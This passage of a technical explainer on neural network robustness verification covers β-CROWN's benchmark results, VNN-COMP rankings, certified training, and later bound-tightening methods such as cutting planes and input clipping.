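Neuron splits and input splits can also be combined. Elsaleh and colleagues tested a combination on a four-dimensional control task for docking a spacecraft. Marabou first spends five seconds splitting neurons. If that fails, the procedure halves the input box along its widest coordinate and tries each half with a time limit 1.5 times as long, repeating these steps as needed. Each half lies inside the original box, so the solver can reuse all the conflicts it found there. On the 491 queries that needed at least one input split, reusing conflicts cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds.

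## How much has it proved, and on networks of what size?

In their 2021 experiments, Wang and colleagues decided 295 of 300 robustness properties of three small CIFAR-10 networks, most of them within ten seconds. On other networks they left from none to a fifth of the test images undecided, and the number of neurons was a poor predictor of which networks were hard to verify.

### Three small networks, one hour per property

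The 300 properties come from a benchmark set called oval20, which Wang and colleagues describe on their code page as a standard test for complete verifiers. It contains the Base, Wide and Deep networks, with 100 properties for each. A property consists of an image, a value of ε and a single rival class, so a proof rules out one wrong answer and not all nine. Each verifier had one hour per property. The table gives the average time in seconds, with the percentage of properties that reached the time limit in brackets:

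| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet (mixed-integer solver) | 2,850 (68%) | 2,418 (46%) | 2,302 (40%) |
| BaBSR with an LP solver | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
| Xu and colleagues (CROWN bounds without β) | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| OVAL (2020 competition entry) | 662 (16%) | 280 (6%) | 95 (1%) |
| BaDNB | 309 (7%) | 166 (4%) | 10.5 (0%) |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 226 (6%) | 118 (3%) | 6.1 (0%) |
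| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

BaDNB, released around the same time as β-CROWN, also uses a graphics processor and the FSB branching rule. It computes its bounds differently, handling the layers separately and using multipliers to make them agree. It is the closest competitor in the table, and β-CROWN with FSB was about two to two and a half times as fast. Wang and colleagues took the competitors' times from the original papers or the 2020 competition report, so the machines were not all the same.

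Against BaBSR with an LP solver, β-CROWN with FSB was 20 times as fast on Base, 37 times on Wide and 480 times on Deep. The abstract nevertheless claims a speedup of "up to three orders of magnitude", which would be a factor of 1,000. (In an earlier workshop abstract, Wang and colleagues had written "close to" three orders.)

The time limit explains much of the difference, because a property that would have taken BaBSR ten hours adds only one hour to its average. On Deep, β-CROWN finished every property, while BaBSR ran out of time on 39, so the true ratio must be higher than 480. It would reach 1,000 if BaBSR needed an average of a little over three hours for each of those 39 properties.

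On Base, the time limit also distorts β-CROWN's average. Three properties timed out, and if each counts as 3,600 seconds, they contribute 108 of the average's 118 seconds. The other 97 took about 10.5 seconds on average. By the same calculation, BaBSR averaged about 1,675 seconds on the 64 properties it finished, or 160 times as long. The two averages cover different sets of properties, and BaBSR's 64 are probably easier.

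Wang and colleagues also plotted the share of properties solved against running time. They found that β-CROWN reached a given share roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than CPU-based verifiers. It solved more than 90% of the properties on each network within ten seconds, by which time most of the other verifiers had solved far fewer or none.

A speedup of three orders of magnitude fairly describes the best cases but overstates the averages. It also fits the time per branch well. On Base, total time divided by the number of branches is 2.3 seconds for BaBSR and about 0.6 milliseconds for β-CROWN, a ratio of roughly 4,000. The gain in total time was smaller because β-CROWN explored many more branches.

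### How much of the speed comes from β?

The comparison with BaBSR changes the bounding method, the branching rule and the hardware all at once. To separate out the hardware, Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN with FSB on one processor core, on 16 cores and on a graphics processor (GPU):

| Hardware | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 core | 249 s | 178 s | 47.5 s |
| 16 cores | 223 s | 172 s | 44.0 s |
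| GPU | 118 s | 78 s | 5.7 s |

Even on a single core, β-CROWN was about 9, 16 and 58 times as fast as the published times for BaBSR with an LP solver, so most of the improvement on Base and Wide doesn't require a GPU. Using 16 cores instead of one barely helped, which the authors think may be due to limitations in PyTorch, the software they used.

Deep gives the cleanest measure of the GPU's speedup. The verifier finished every property on all three kinds of hardware and needed the same number of branches, 41 on average, so the times differ only because of how quickly it processed them. The GPU was about eight times as fast as one core. On Base, the average time for properties that didn't time out falls from about 110 seconds on one core to 10.5 on the GPU. The overall averages differ by only a factor of two because timeouts dominate them again, with four on one core and three on the GPU.

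Large batches also make GPU time easier to use. On Base, the GPU version explored an average of 208,000 branches per property in less than half the time the single-core version took to explore 7,900. Much of this extra searching went into hard properties that neither version could finish quickly.

Another experiment switched off the tuning of α or β. In these runs the verifier did not jointly optimise the hidden-neuron bounds, and the brackets again show timeouts:

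| Tuned | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| α only | 234 s (6%) | 148 s (4%) | 5.8 s (0%) |
| β only | 174 s (4%) | 103 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |
| α and β | 140 s (3%) | 91 s (2%) | 5.2 s (0%) |

Tuning β helped more than tuning α, and tuning both worked best. But the differences on Base and Wide come from very few properties. On Base, adding β to α reduced the average time by 94 seconds and the number of timeouts from six to three. Three timeouts add 108 seconds to an average over 100 properties, so they can account for the entire gain. On Wide, two fewer timeouts can also account for the entire gain. β seems to matter most for a handful of hard properties, as one would expect, since they require the most splits.

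On Deep, where nothing timed out, adding β reduced the average number of branches from 260 to 100 but saved only about half a second, because the GPU can process a hundred or so extra branches in one batch.

Xu and colleagues' verifier averaged 695 seconds on Base. Wang and colleagues' code took 234 seconds even with β switched off, so β does not explain that drop. Turning β on saved another 94 seconds, and joint optimisation of the hidden-neuron bounds, described earlier, saved 22 more.

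### From one rival class to whole images

To count towards verified accuracy, an image needs a proof against every rival class. Wang and colleagues tested this on networks from earlier papers, stopping the search early and counting the images proved by then. One of them, MNIST CNN-A-Adv, shows what each part of the method contributes. Its developers trained it on adversarial examples, and the test allowed changes of ε = 0.3, almost a third of the full brightness range. There were 200 test images:

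| Method | Verified accuracy | Images proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% | 2 | 0.1 s |
| CROWN with optimised slopes | 14.0% | 28 | 2.7 s |
| Branch and bound without β | 66.0% | 132 | 49 s |
| Branch and bound with β | 70.5% | 141 | 21 s |
| Upper limit from a PGD attack | 76.5% | 153 | |

Branch and bound made by far the largest difference, adding 104 images to the 28 that optimised slopes could prove. Turning on β added nine more and cut the average time by more than half. Twelve images remained undecided.

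This is a better test of β than the comparison with Xu and colleagues' published times, because both branch-and-bound rows use the same code. On the seven networks in this group, β raised verified accuracy by between 0 and 8.5 percentage points, and by a little over four on average. All values below are percentages. The CIFAR-10 networks were tested at ε = 2/255:

| Network | SDP-FO | PRIMA | Without β | With β | PGD limit |
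|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 43.4 | 44.5 | 66.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 32.8 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 46.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 46.0 | 53.5 | 51.5 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 39.6 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 39.6 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 41.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 57.5 |

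On CNN-B-Adv, the hardest network, β-CROWN proved 93 of 200 images robust. Another 70 were misclassified or successfully attacked, and 37 stayed undecided. Without splitting, CROWN proved 43 images whether or not its slopes were optimised.

SDP-FO and PRIMA start from tighter relaxations than β-CROWN. SDP-FO uses semidefinite programming, which also tracks products of neuron values, and PRIMA adds constraints that link several neurons. β-CROWN still had the highest verified accuracy on every network, so here solving many subproblems with looser bounds worked better than solving a few with tighter bounds.

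The claim that β-CROWN is three orders of magnitude faster is justified against SDP-FO, even on average times. β-CROWN took between 6 and 50 seconds per image, compared with more than 20 hours for SDP-FO. SDP-FO needed two to three hours on a GPU for each property, and Wang and colleagues estimated that checking 200 images would take 5,400 GPU-hours, so they copied its accuracies from the original paper.

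Copying SDP-FO's accuracies weakens the comparison a little, because its test set must have been different. With 200 images, each image counts for half a percentage point, so a figure such as 43.4% is impossible. The choice of images could explain β-CROWN's 1.9-point lead on CNN-A-Mix, but not its 27-point lead on the MNIST network.

A separate test compared the bounds from β-CROWN and SDP-FO on 100 random images for each of two networks, using only the rival class with the highest score. β-CROWN's bound was tighter for every image. β-CROWN had three minutes per image, while SDP-FO took 178 minutes on average, about 60 times as long.

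PRIMA came closer to matching β-CROWN. On CNN-B-Adv-4 it verified 53.5% of the images, one image fewer than β-CROWN, but took 44 seconds on average instead of 12. On three of the CIFAR-10 networks PRIMA was slightly to moderately faster, with 20 processor cores alongside its GPU while β-CROWN had one core. PRIMA's developers had reported a better result on CNN-A-Mix, but Wang and colleagues found that it came from a selection of 100 images. When they reran the same command on their own 200 images, PRIMA verified 37.5%.

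### More neurons do not always make verification harder

A second group of nine networks, with 1,000 images each, shows how little the size of a network can say about the difficulty of verifying it. In this table, "5 × 100" stands for a fully connected network with layers of 100 neurons, and all values are percentages:

| Network | CROWN | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5 × 100 | 16.0 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
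| MNIST 8 × 100 | 18.2 | 42.8 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| MNIST 5 × 200 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 77.4 | 90.1 |
| MNIST 8 × 200 | 25.9 | 62.4 | 73.5 | 91.1 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 15.8 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 71.1 | 77.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 35.9 | 44.6 | 46.3 | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 42.1 | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

The four fully connected networks are the smallest in the table, with at most about 1,600 hidden neurons each. Yet they have the largest gaps between what β-CROWN proved and the upper limit, from 13 to 20 points. CIFAR-10 ConvBig has a gap of only 3.4 points, although it has about 40 times as many ReLUs as the largest of the four.

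The mixed-integer solver mentioned earlier also contributed to these four networks' accuracies by tightening some of the bounds on their hidden neurons before the search began. Wang and colleagues say this is not practical for much larger networks.

The layer descriptions in the paper are enough to work out the approximate size of most of the networks:

| Network | Parameters | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
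| CIFAR-10 Base | 106,000 | 3,172 |
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 166,000 | 4,804 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 215,000 | 6,244 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 2.0 million | 48,064 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 2.1 million | 16,634 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 2.5 million | 62,464 |

β-CROWN left 18.5% of the images undecided on CNN-B-Adv and 3.4% on CIFAR-10 ConvBig, though the two networks have similar numbers of parameters and ConvBig has almost four times as many ReLUs. The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to difficulty than either count. In the example from Zhou and colleagues mentioned earlier, whose layers have the same widths as those of Wide, between 13% and 26% of the neurons are unstable. Even that number is only a rough guide, because an unstable neuron that hardly affects the margin may never need a split, while one with a wide range and a large weight can make the bound too loose to be useful.

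Larger networks still slow the search, because each bound takes longer to compute and the batches are smaller, with only 10 subproblems at a time for CIFAR-10 ConvBig. If a property of ConvBig needed hundreds of thousands of splits, as some properties of Base do, the search would be unlikely to finish. The large networks that β-CROWN verified well usually needed only a short search, which took an average of 15 seconds per image on ConvBig.

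In 2021 Wang and colleagues acknowledged that verifiers of this kind were "far from the ImageNet scale". ImageNet is a collection of photographs that are much larger and more detailed than CIFAR-10's.

### The competitions since 2021

α,β-CROWN, the verifier built around β-CROWN, won the 2021 round of VNN-COMP against a field of 12 tools. It was still ahead four years later. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list these places:

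| Place | Tool | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | GPU |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | GPU |
| 3 | PyRAT | processor cores only |
| 4 | CORA | GPU |
| 5 | NNV | GPU |
| 6 | nnenum | processor cores only |
| 7 | SobolBox | processor cores only |

An eighth team withdrew during the evaluation. The organisers tried a different scoring scheme, which swapped the ranks of NNV and nnenum but left the top three unchanged. Ladner and colleagues report that the next VNN-COMP round, scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon, had the same winner.

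The competition is a more independent test than the tables in a verifier's own paper, because the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost and the teams have to fix their settings before the final test cases become public. In 2025 the regular track had 16 benchmarks and an extended track had nine. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participating teams voted for it, so the teams had some influence over what was tested.

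A tool's total score doesn't show how many properties it proved or how hard each benchmark was. The tool with the most points on a benchmark receives 100, and the others receive scores in proportion to their points, so every benchmark has the same weight. Suppose a benchmark has 100 properties, and the best tool solves five while another solves three, with no wrong answers. Their scores are 100 and 60, the same as if they had solved 95 and 57.

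A tool's rank also depends on how many benchmarks it enters, since it scores no points on those it skips. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered every benchmark and NeuralSAT entered every regular one, while nnenum entered twelve in all and CORA nine. A tool can therefore rank low because it supports few kinds of network, even if it does well on those.

The result also doesn't show how much β contributed, because by 2025 α,β-CROWN included cutting planes, clipping and support for activation functions other than ReLU, and could use a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, also gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA and combines them with a search modelled on SAT solvers. The top two places are therefore good evidence for linear bound propagation on GPUs, but PyRAT's third place shows that a tool can do well without a GPU.

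The 2025 benchmarks went beyond the networks of 2021 to include VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with about 138 million parameters, and classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. α,β-CROWN was entered in all of these benchmarks. This shows that the software can load and bound such networks, but not that it can prove them robust to the perturbations usual for small images. If ε is tiny or only a few pixels may change, most neurons can stay stable even in a very large network, and the proof may need few splits or none.

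### Training a network so that it is easier to verify

The methods so far verify a fixed network. *Certified training* instead adjusts the network's weights to improve a guaranteed bound computed during training, so that the finished network is easier to verify.

An ordinary classifier learns by reducing a loss that depends on its margins at each training image x₀. With fₖ for the margin over rival class k, the usual loss is

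log( 1 + Σₖ exp(−fₖ(x₀)) ),

which is small when every margin is large. Certified training replaces each margin with a lower bound Lₖ that holds on the whole box around x₀:

log( 1 + Σₖ exp(−Lₖ) ).

The result is an upper bound on the loss at every point in the box, so reducing it also reduces the worst-case loss. Adversarial training, which produced the seven networks used in the comparison with SDP-FO, also aims to reduce the worst-case loss, but it does so by training on attacked images and doesn't specifically encourage tight bounds.

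The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows the effect. Interval arithmetic gives it a lower bound of −1.25 on the box around (0, 0), although the true minimum is 0.75. If all the weights on the inputs are halved, the neurons' outputs lie between 0 and 1 and between 0 and 1.5. The interval bound becomes 0 − 1.5 + 1.75 = 0.25, which proves the property without α, β or any splits.

Both networks have a margin of 1.75 at (0, 0), so their ordinary loss there is 0.16. The certified loss falls from 1.50 to 0.58 with the smaller weights, so certified training favours them.

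Smaller weights also make the network less responsive to its input, which can reduce its accuracy. Suppose the input (2, −2) belongs to the rival class. The original network classifies it correctly, since f = 0 − 2 + 1.75 = −0.25. With the halved weights, f = 0 − 1 + 1.75 = 0.75, so the network misclassifies it. Real training would also adjust the other weights and might recover some of the lost accuracy, but the two aims still conflict.

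The conflict grows with ε. If the input weights are multiplied by t, the interval bound on a box of radius ε is 1.75 − 3tε. This is positive only if t is below 0.58/ε, so quadrupling ε, for example from 2/255 to 8/255, cuts the largest permitted t to a quarter. Training has to make the network flatter over a wider region, while the distances between images of different classes stay the same.

Training can also make neurons stable by moving their pre-activations away from zero, which leaves fewer neurons to split, as in the large networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified. Wang and colleagues observe that for a long time, only networks trained with verification in mind had reasonable verified accuracy. β-CROWN is valuable partly because it also gets useful results on networks trained without verification in mind.

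Bounds used during training have to be quick to compute because the program recomputes them at every step, so intervals or a single pass of linear propagation are more practical than a full search. A stronger verifier can still be useful after training, since it may prove the network robust on images where the faster bound could not.

But a network can be easy to verify without being robust. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet in the nine-network comparison, CROWN alone verified 24.1% of the images, and β-CROWN verified 24.8%, the upper limit, in 1.6 seconds per image. The network misclassified the other 75.2%, either as given or after an attack perturbed them, so a better verifier could not have raised its verified accuracy.

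## What keeps the bounds loose, and how have later methods tightened them?

The true minimum of the two-neuron network is 0.75, but no choice of α raises the lower bound above −0.25 because the verifier encloses each ReLU separately. Several methods released since 2021 get tighter bounds by accounting for the inputs that neurons share.

### The convex relaxation barrier

This limit takes its name from *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The LP's triangle is the smallest convex set that contains ReLU's graph between l and u. Any convex relaxation that handles neurons one at a time must contain these triangles, so its bound cannot be higher than the triangle LP's. The paper also proves that the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem gives the same best bound as the triangle LP.

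The barrier also limits Beta-CROWN within each subproblem, where its bound can't be tighter than the one from solving LPs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer. Splitting gets past the barrier because it replaces a neuron's triangle relaxation with two exact linear pieces.

To measure how much the barrier matters, the paper solved all those LPs on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table covers three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and gives the percentage of test images proved robust. The fast method is the Wong–Kolter dual, and the mixed-integer solver had an hour per problem:

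| Training | ε | Fast method | All LPs solved exactly | Mixed-integer solver | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 79.6 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 65.6 | 83.8 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 85.6 |

On the adversarially trained network, solving the LPs exactly added about 10 points to the fast method's result, and the mixed-integer solver added another 27, so most of the looseness came from the triangle relaxation itself. On the network with certified training, the relaxation lowered the result by less than three points.

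### What a joint constraint adds

At the input (1, −1), the two-neuron network has z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, so the neurons output 0 and 1. The second neuron's triangle also allows an output of 2, because the point (1, 2) is a weighted average of two points on ReLU's graph, (3, 3) with weight 2/3 and (−3, 0) with weight 1/3. But z₂ is 3 only at the input (1, 1) and −3 only at (−1, −1). Averaging those inputs with the same weights gives (1/3, 1/3) instead of (1, −1), and averaging the first neuron's outputs at those inputs gives 4/3 instead of 0. Separate triangles allow this mismatch, but a joint constraint can exclude it.

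With ẑ for a neuron's output after ReLU, one such constraint is

ẑ₂ − ẑ₁ ≤ 0.5(z₂ − z₁) + 0.5.

It holds because ẑ₂ − ẑ₁ is at most ReLU(z₂ − z₁). Since z₂ − z₁ = x₁ lies between −1 and 1, the usual upper line for this ReLU is 0.5x₁ + 0.5. The two triangles imply only a weaker version of the constraint, with 1.5 in place of the final 0.5. This difference of 1 is the whole gap in the bound. With the joint constraint,

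f = 1.75 − (ẑ₂ − ẑ₁) ≥ 1.25 − 0.5x₁ ≥ 0.75,

which is the exact minimum, without any splits.

A constraint can also pass the barrier while involving only one ReLU. The triangle relates ẑ₂ to the sum z₂ = 2x₁ + x₂, but a tighter relaxation relates it to the inputs individually:

ẑ₂ ≤ 0.5x₁ + x₂ + 1.5 and ẑ₂ ≤ 1.5x₁ + 1.5.

The average of these two lines is the triangle's upper line. Weighting them 3/4 and 1/4 instead, and setting α = 0.75 for the first neuron, cancels both inputs and leaves f ≥ 0.25. This is looser than the joint constraint's bound but still proves the property. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) reports that a fast propagation method based on such a relaxation verified more than the best possible method limited to triangles.

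### Groups of neurons

kPoly and its successor PRIMA compute joint constraints for small groups of neurons. A layer of 100 unstable neurons contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so these methods can't consider every group in a large layer. MN-BaB later combined PRIMA's constraints with branch and bound.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, point out that such constraints cover only neurons in one layer or two adjacent ones, and often require an LP solver. They had noticed that a mixed-integer solver sometimes needed little or no branching to settle problems on which the leading verifiers timed out, because it found good *cutting planes*, or cuts. These are inequalities that exclude some of the points a relaxation allows, but none that the network can actually produce.

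### General cuts in bound propagation

GCP-CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, lets bound propagation use any linear cut. It describes each unstable neuron's state with a variable r, which is 1 for on and 0 for off, and replaces the upper line with two constraints:

ẑ ≤ ur and ẑ ≤ z − l(1 − r).

If r may take any value from 0 to 1, these two constraints describe the same triangle as before. The advantage is that a cut can now involve r as well:

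Σ (h·z + g·ẑ + q·r) ≤ d,

where the sum runs over all hidden layers and h, g and q are the cut's coefficients.

Each cut gets its own multiplier β ≥ 0, and the method adds β times (left side − d) to the formula for f. The bound remains valid for the same reason as with a split. During the backward pass, βg changes the coefficients on the ReLU outputs, βh changes those on the pre-activations, and βq can change the upper lines. A split such as z ≤ 0 is the simplest cut, with a single coefficient of 1 and d = 0, so β-CROWN is a special case of GCP-CROWN.

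The joint constraint for the two-neuron network is also a cut. With α = 0.5, adding it to the formula gives

f ≥ −0.5x₁ + 0.25 + β for 0 ≤ β ≤ 1,

so the bound is β − 0.25. Any β above 0.25 proves the property, and at β = 1 the ReLU terms cancel and the bound is exact.

Zhang and colleagues get their cuts from the mixed-integer solver CPLEX, with its branching switched off. CPLEX runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU, and the verifier collects any new cuts at each round. CPLEX works only on the original, unsplit problem, so its cuts hold in every subproblem. Because the cuts arrive gradually, the verifier handles the subproblems with the highest bounds first and leaves the hard ones until it has stronger cuts.

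On the 300 oval20 properties, GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to finish every one within the hour. The table gives average times and numbers of branches, with the β-CROWN figures from 2021:

| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 118 s; 208,018 | 4.1 s; 2,581 |
| Wide | 78 s; 116,913 | 3.0 s; 2,095 |
| Deep | 5.7 s; 41 | 3.9 s; 111 |

Much of the gain on Base and Wide comes from the five properties on which β-CROWN timed out. GCP-CROWN took only a few minutes on its slowest property. It was also faster on Deep, despite using more branches.

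oval21 is a harder set of 30 properties, 27 of which withstood a PGD attack. α,β-CROWN had proved 11 of them at the 2021 competition. GCP-CROWN proved 23 according to the paper's table, though its text says 22. The table's timeout rate is consistent with 23. A mixed-integer solver given good hidden-neuron bounds proved 15, so neither the cuts nor the fast search explains the improvement alone. At VNN-COMP 2022, which used a different sample of 30, α,β-CROWN with GCP-CROWN proved 25 and MN-BaB came second with 19.

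### Cuts from finished subproblems

BICCOS, released in 2024, uses the conflicts described earlier as cuts, so it doesn't need a mixed-integer solver.

Suppose the search on the two-neuron network has proved the subproblem with z₁ < 0 and z₂ ≥ 0. A counterexample then can't have neuron 1 off and neuron 2 on, which gives the cut r₂ − r₁ ≤ 0. This cut doesn't help in the branch z₁ ≥ 0, where r₁ is already 1. But z₂ ≥ 0 alone gives a lower bound of 0.75, so the split on z₁ can be dropped. This gives the stronger cut r₂ ≤ 0, which turns neuron 2 off in the branch z₁ ≥ 0 and raises the bound there from −0.25 to 1.75.

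Unlike the earlier cuts, this one excludes real inputs, such as (1, 1). It is sound because the verifier has already proved that the margin is positive at those inputs.

Zhou and colleagues compared both kinds of cut on the same hardware, using the seven networks from the comparison with SDP-FO. On the MNIST network, β-CROWN verified 71.0% of the 200 images, GCP-CROWN verified 71.5%, and BICCOS verified 76.0%, one image short of the upper limit. On each of the six CIFAR-10 networks, BICCOS verified zero to three more images than GCP-CROWN.

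### Clipping the input region

Cuts tighten the final bound but leave the ranges of the hidden neurons as they were before the first split. Zhou and colleagues' Clip-and-Verify updates those ranges without propagating all the bounds again. It keeps the linear functions that bound each hidden neuron in terms of the input and minimises or maximises them over a smaller region.

A split on z ≤ 0 gives a constraint for that smaller region. If z is in the first layer, it is linear in the input. If z is in a deeper layer, its stored linear lower bound must also be at most 0. Both cases give a constraint of the form aᵀx + c ≤ 0 on the input x, which the method can use in two ways.

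*Relaxed clipping* shrinks the input box. For each coordinate, it sets all the others to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, and then works out how far this coordinate can still go. Zhou and colleagues give an example with x₁ between −1 and 2, x₂ between −2 and 1, and

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6, z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

The split z₁ ≤ 0 requires x₁ ≤ 7x₂ − 6. Since x₂ ≤ 1, this gives x₁ ≤ 1, and since x₁ ≥ −1, it gives x₂ ≥ 5/7. On this smaller box, the upper bound on z₂ falls from 5 to about −2.7, so the second neuron is off and needs no split.

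*Complete clipping* keeps the constraint itself and optimises a chosen neuron's bound under it, using the sorting method described earlier. In the example it lowers the upper bound on z₂ slightly further, to −3. The difference is larger in the earlier two-neuron network, where the split x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 still allows each coordinate every value from −1 to 1. Relaxed clipping therefore changes nothing there, while complete clipping lowers the upper bound on z₂ from 3 to 1, as β′ did. With thousands of inputs, the other coordinates can usually offset any value of a single one, so relaxed clipping should help most when there are few inputs.

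An LP solver could do the same job as complete clipping, but it would be much slower. On one aircraft collision avoidance problem, each round of clipping took 0.0028 seconds, while an LP solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds to reach about the same accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of clipping on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box. The parts of the box that a linear bound has already proved supply the constraints here. The benchmarks cover stable controllers (lsnc), aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) and networks used in computer systems (nn4sys). The table gives the number of subproblems, in millions, and the total time for the properties proved. The relaxed version also splits each box before clipping it, so that it can clip the two halves separately:

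| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3; 115 s | 66.4; 98 s | 5.3; 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2; 281 s | 2.6; 150 s | 1.5; 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4; 1,581 s | 2.3; 1,166 s | 2.1; 2,846 s |

Complete clipping needed the fewest subproblems on all three benchmarks, but it was fastest only on lsnc. On nn4sys it cut the number of subproblems by about half but took 80% longer than α,β-CROWN without clipping. Clipping proved one more property on acasxu and no more on the other two benchmarks.

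On image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, clipping did increase the number of images proved. All values below are percentages of 200 images:

| Network or benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Clipping | Clipping and BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 56.5 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
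| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 63.0 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

BICCOS helped more on the three smaller networks, and clipping helped more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On those two benchmarks, the gain from using both methods is roughly the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they remove different kinds of looseness. Even with both methods, 27 of the 200 images for CNN-B-Adv remain undecided, compared with 37 in 2021.

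### Joint constraints for two or three neurons

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* returns to joint constraints but computes them for only two or three neurons at a time. The method scores the unstable neurons with a rule adapted from branching, finds the layer with the highest total score, and selects that layer's highest-scoring neurons. It then subtracts a line from each selected neuron's ReLU output and bounds sums and differences of the results. For d neurons there are 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 sign patterns, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

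To tighten the constant in each constraint, the method bounds the expression separately for every combination of on and off neurons and keeps the weakest bound. For the joint constraint on the two-neuron network, the largest value of ẑ₂ − ẑ₁ − 0.5(z₂ − z₁) is 0.5 in each of the four combinations, so the constant is 0.5. The verifier has in effect split both neurons, but it merges the results into one inequality instead of leaving four subproblems to prove.

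The paper reports tests of the method in Marabou on 344 robustness questions about small MNIST networks, with a time limit of almost four hours per question. Marabou settled 301 questions with the new constraints and 202 with its usual DeepPoly bounds. A version that built constraints for nearly all unstable neurons settled only 94, because computing them took too long. On one network that version did better, settling all 36 questions instead of 29, but it took about 6,500 seconds on average instead of 54.

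These results don't show whether α,β-CROWN would benefit. The baseline was DeepPoly on two-core machines, and most of the questions were about networks with activation functions other than plain ReLU. The method also used the new constraints only before the first split, because repeating the calculation in each subproblem would have been too slow.

### When a tighter bound is worth its cost

A tighter bound saves time only if it reduces the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it increases the average time for each. Complete clipping saved time on lsnc, where it cut the number of subproblems by a factor of about 27 and each took about 20 times as long. Total time rose on nn4sys because the number of subproblems fell only by a factor of 2.1, while each took 3.7 times as long.

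A verifier can often improve this balance by tightening only some of the neurons. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, Zhou and colleagues averaged 26.1 seconds when tightening ten neurons per layer, 24.3 seconds with twenty and 36.5 seconds with all of them, although tightening all of them left the fewest subproblems. On lsnc, however, tightening every neuron was fastest. On CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix, tightening the top twenty neurons proved two more images, but the average time rose slightly, from 4.20 to 4.24 seconds. The paper's text claims a saving of up to 19% in this experiment, but its figures do not support this.

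Clipping helps most on difficult properties. On the simpler acasxu properties, complete clipping increased the average time from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds. On one hard property it reduced the time from 19.2 to 3.6 seconds, and it solved another in 6.9 seconds that α,β-CROWN could not solve within the time limit. On a controller for a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days, while relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. On a version of the task with a larger region to verify, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

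## Why is the method used with ℓ∞ perturbations, and what changes with others?

Beta-CROWN does not depend on the ℓ∞ ball. Wang and colleagues use that ball throughout their paper, so it is easy to assume that the method needs it, but they note that other ℓp norms work too. The ℓp ball of radius ε around x₀ contains every input whose change v = x − x₀ satisfies

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … )^(1/p) ≤ ε.

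With p = 2, the ℓp distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ball is round. With p = 1, it is the sum of the absolute changes, and in two dimensions the ball is a diamond. As p grows, the largest change counts for more, and the ℓ∞ distance is simply the largest absolute change.

### The dual norm

The norm enters the calculation only where the verifier minimises a linear function over the input set. For an ℓp ball, Hölder's inequality gives the minimum of aᵀx + c as

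aᵀx₀ + c − ε‖a‖ₚ′, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1.

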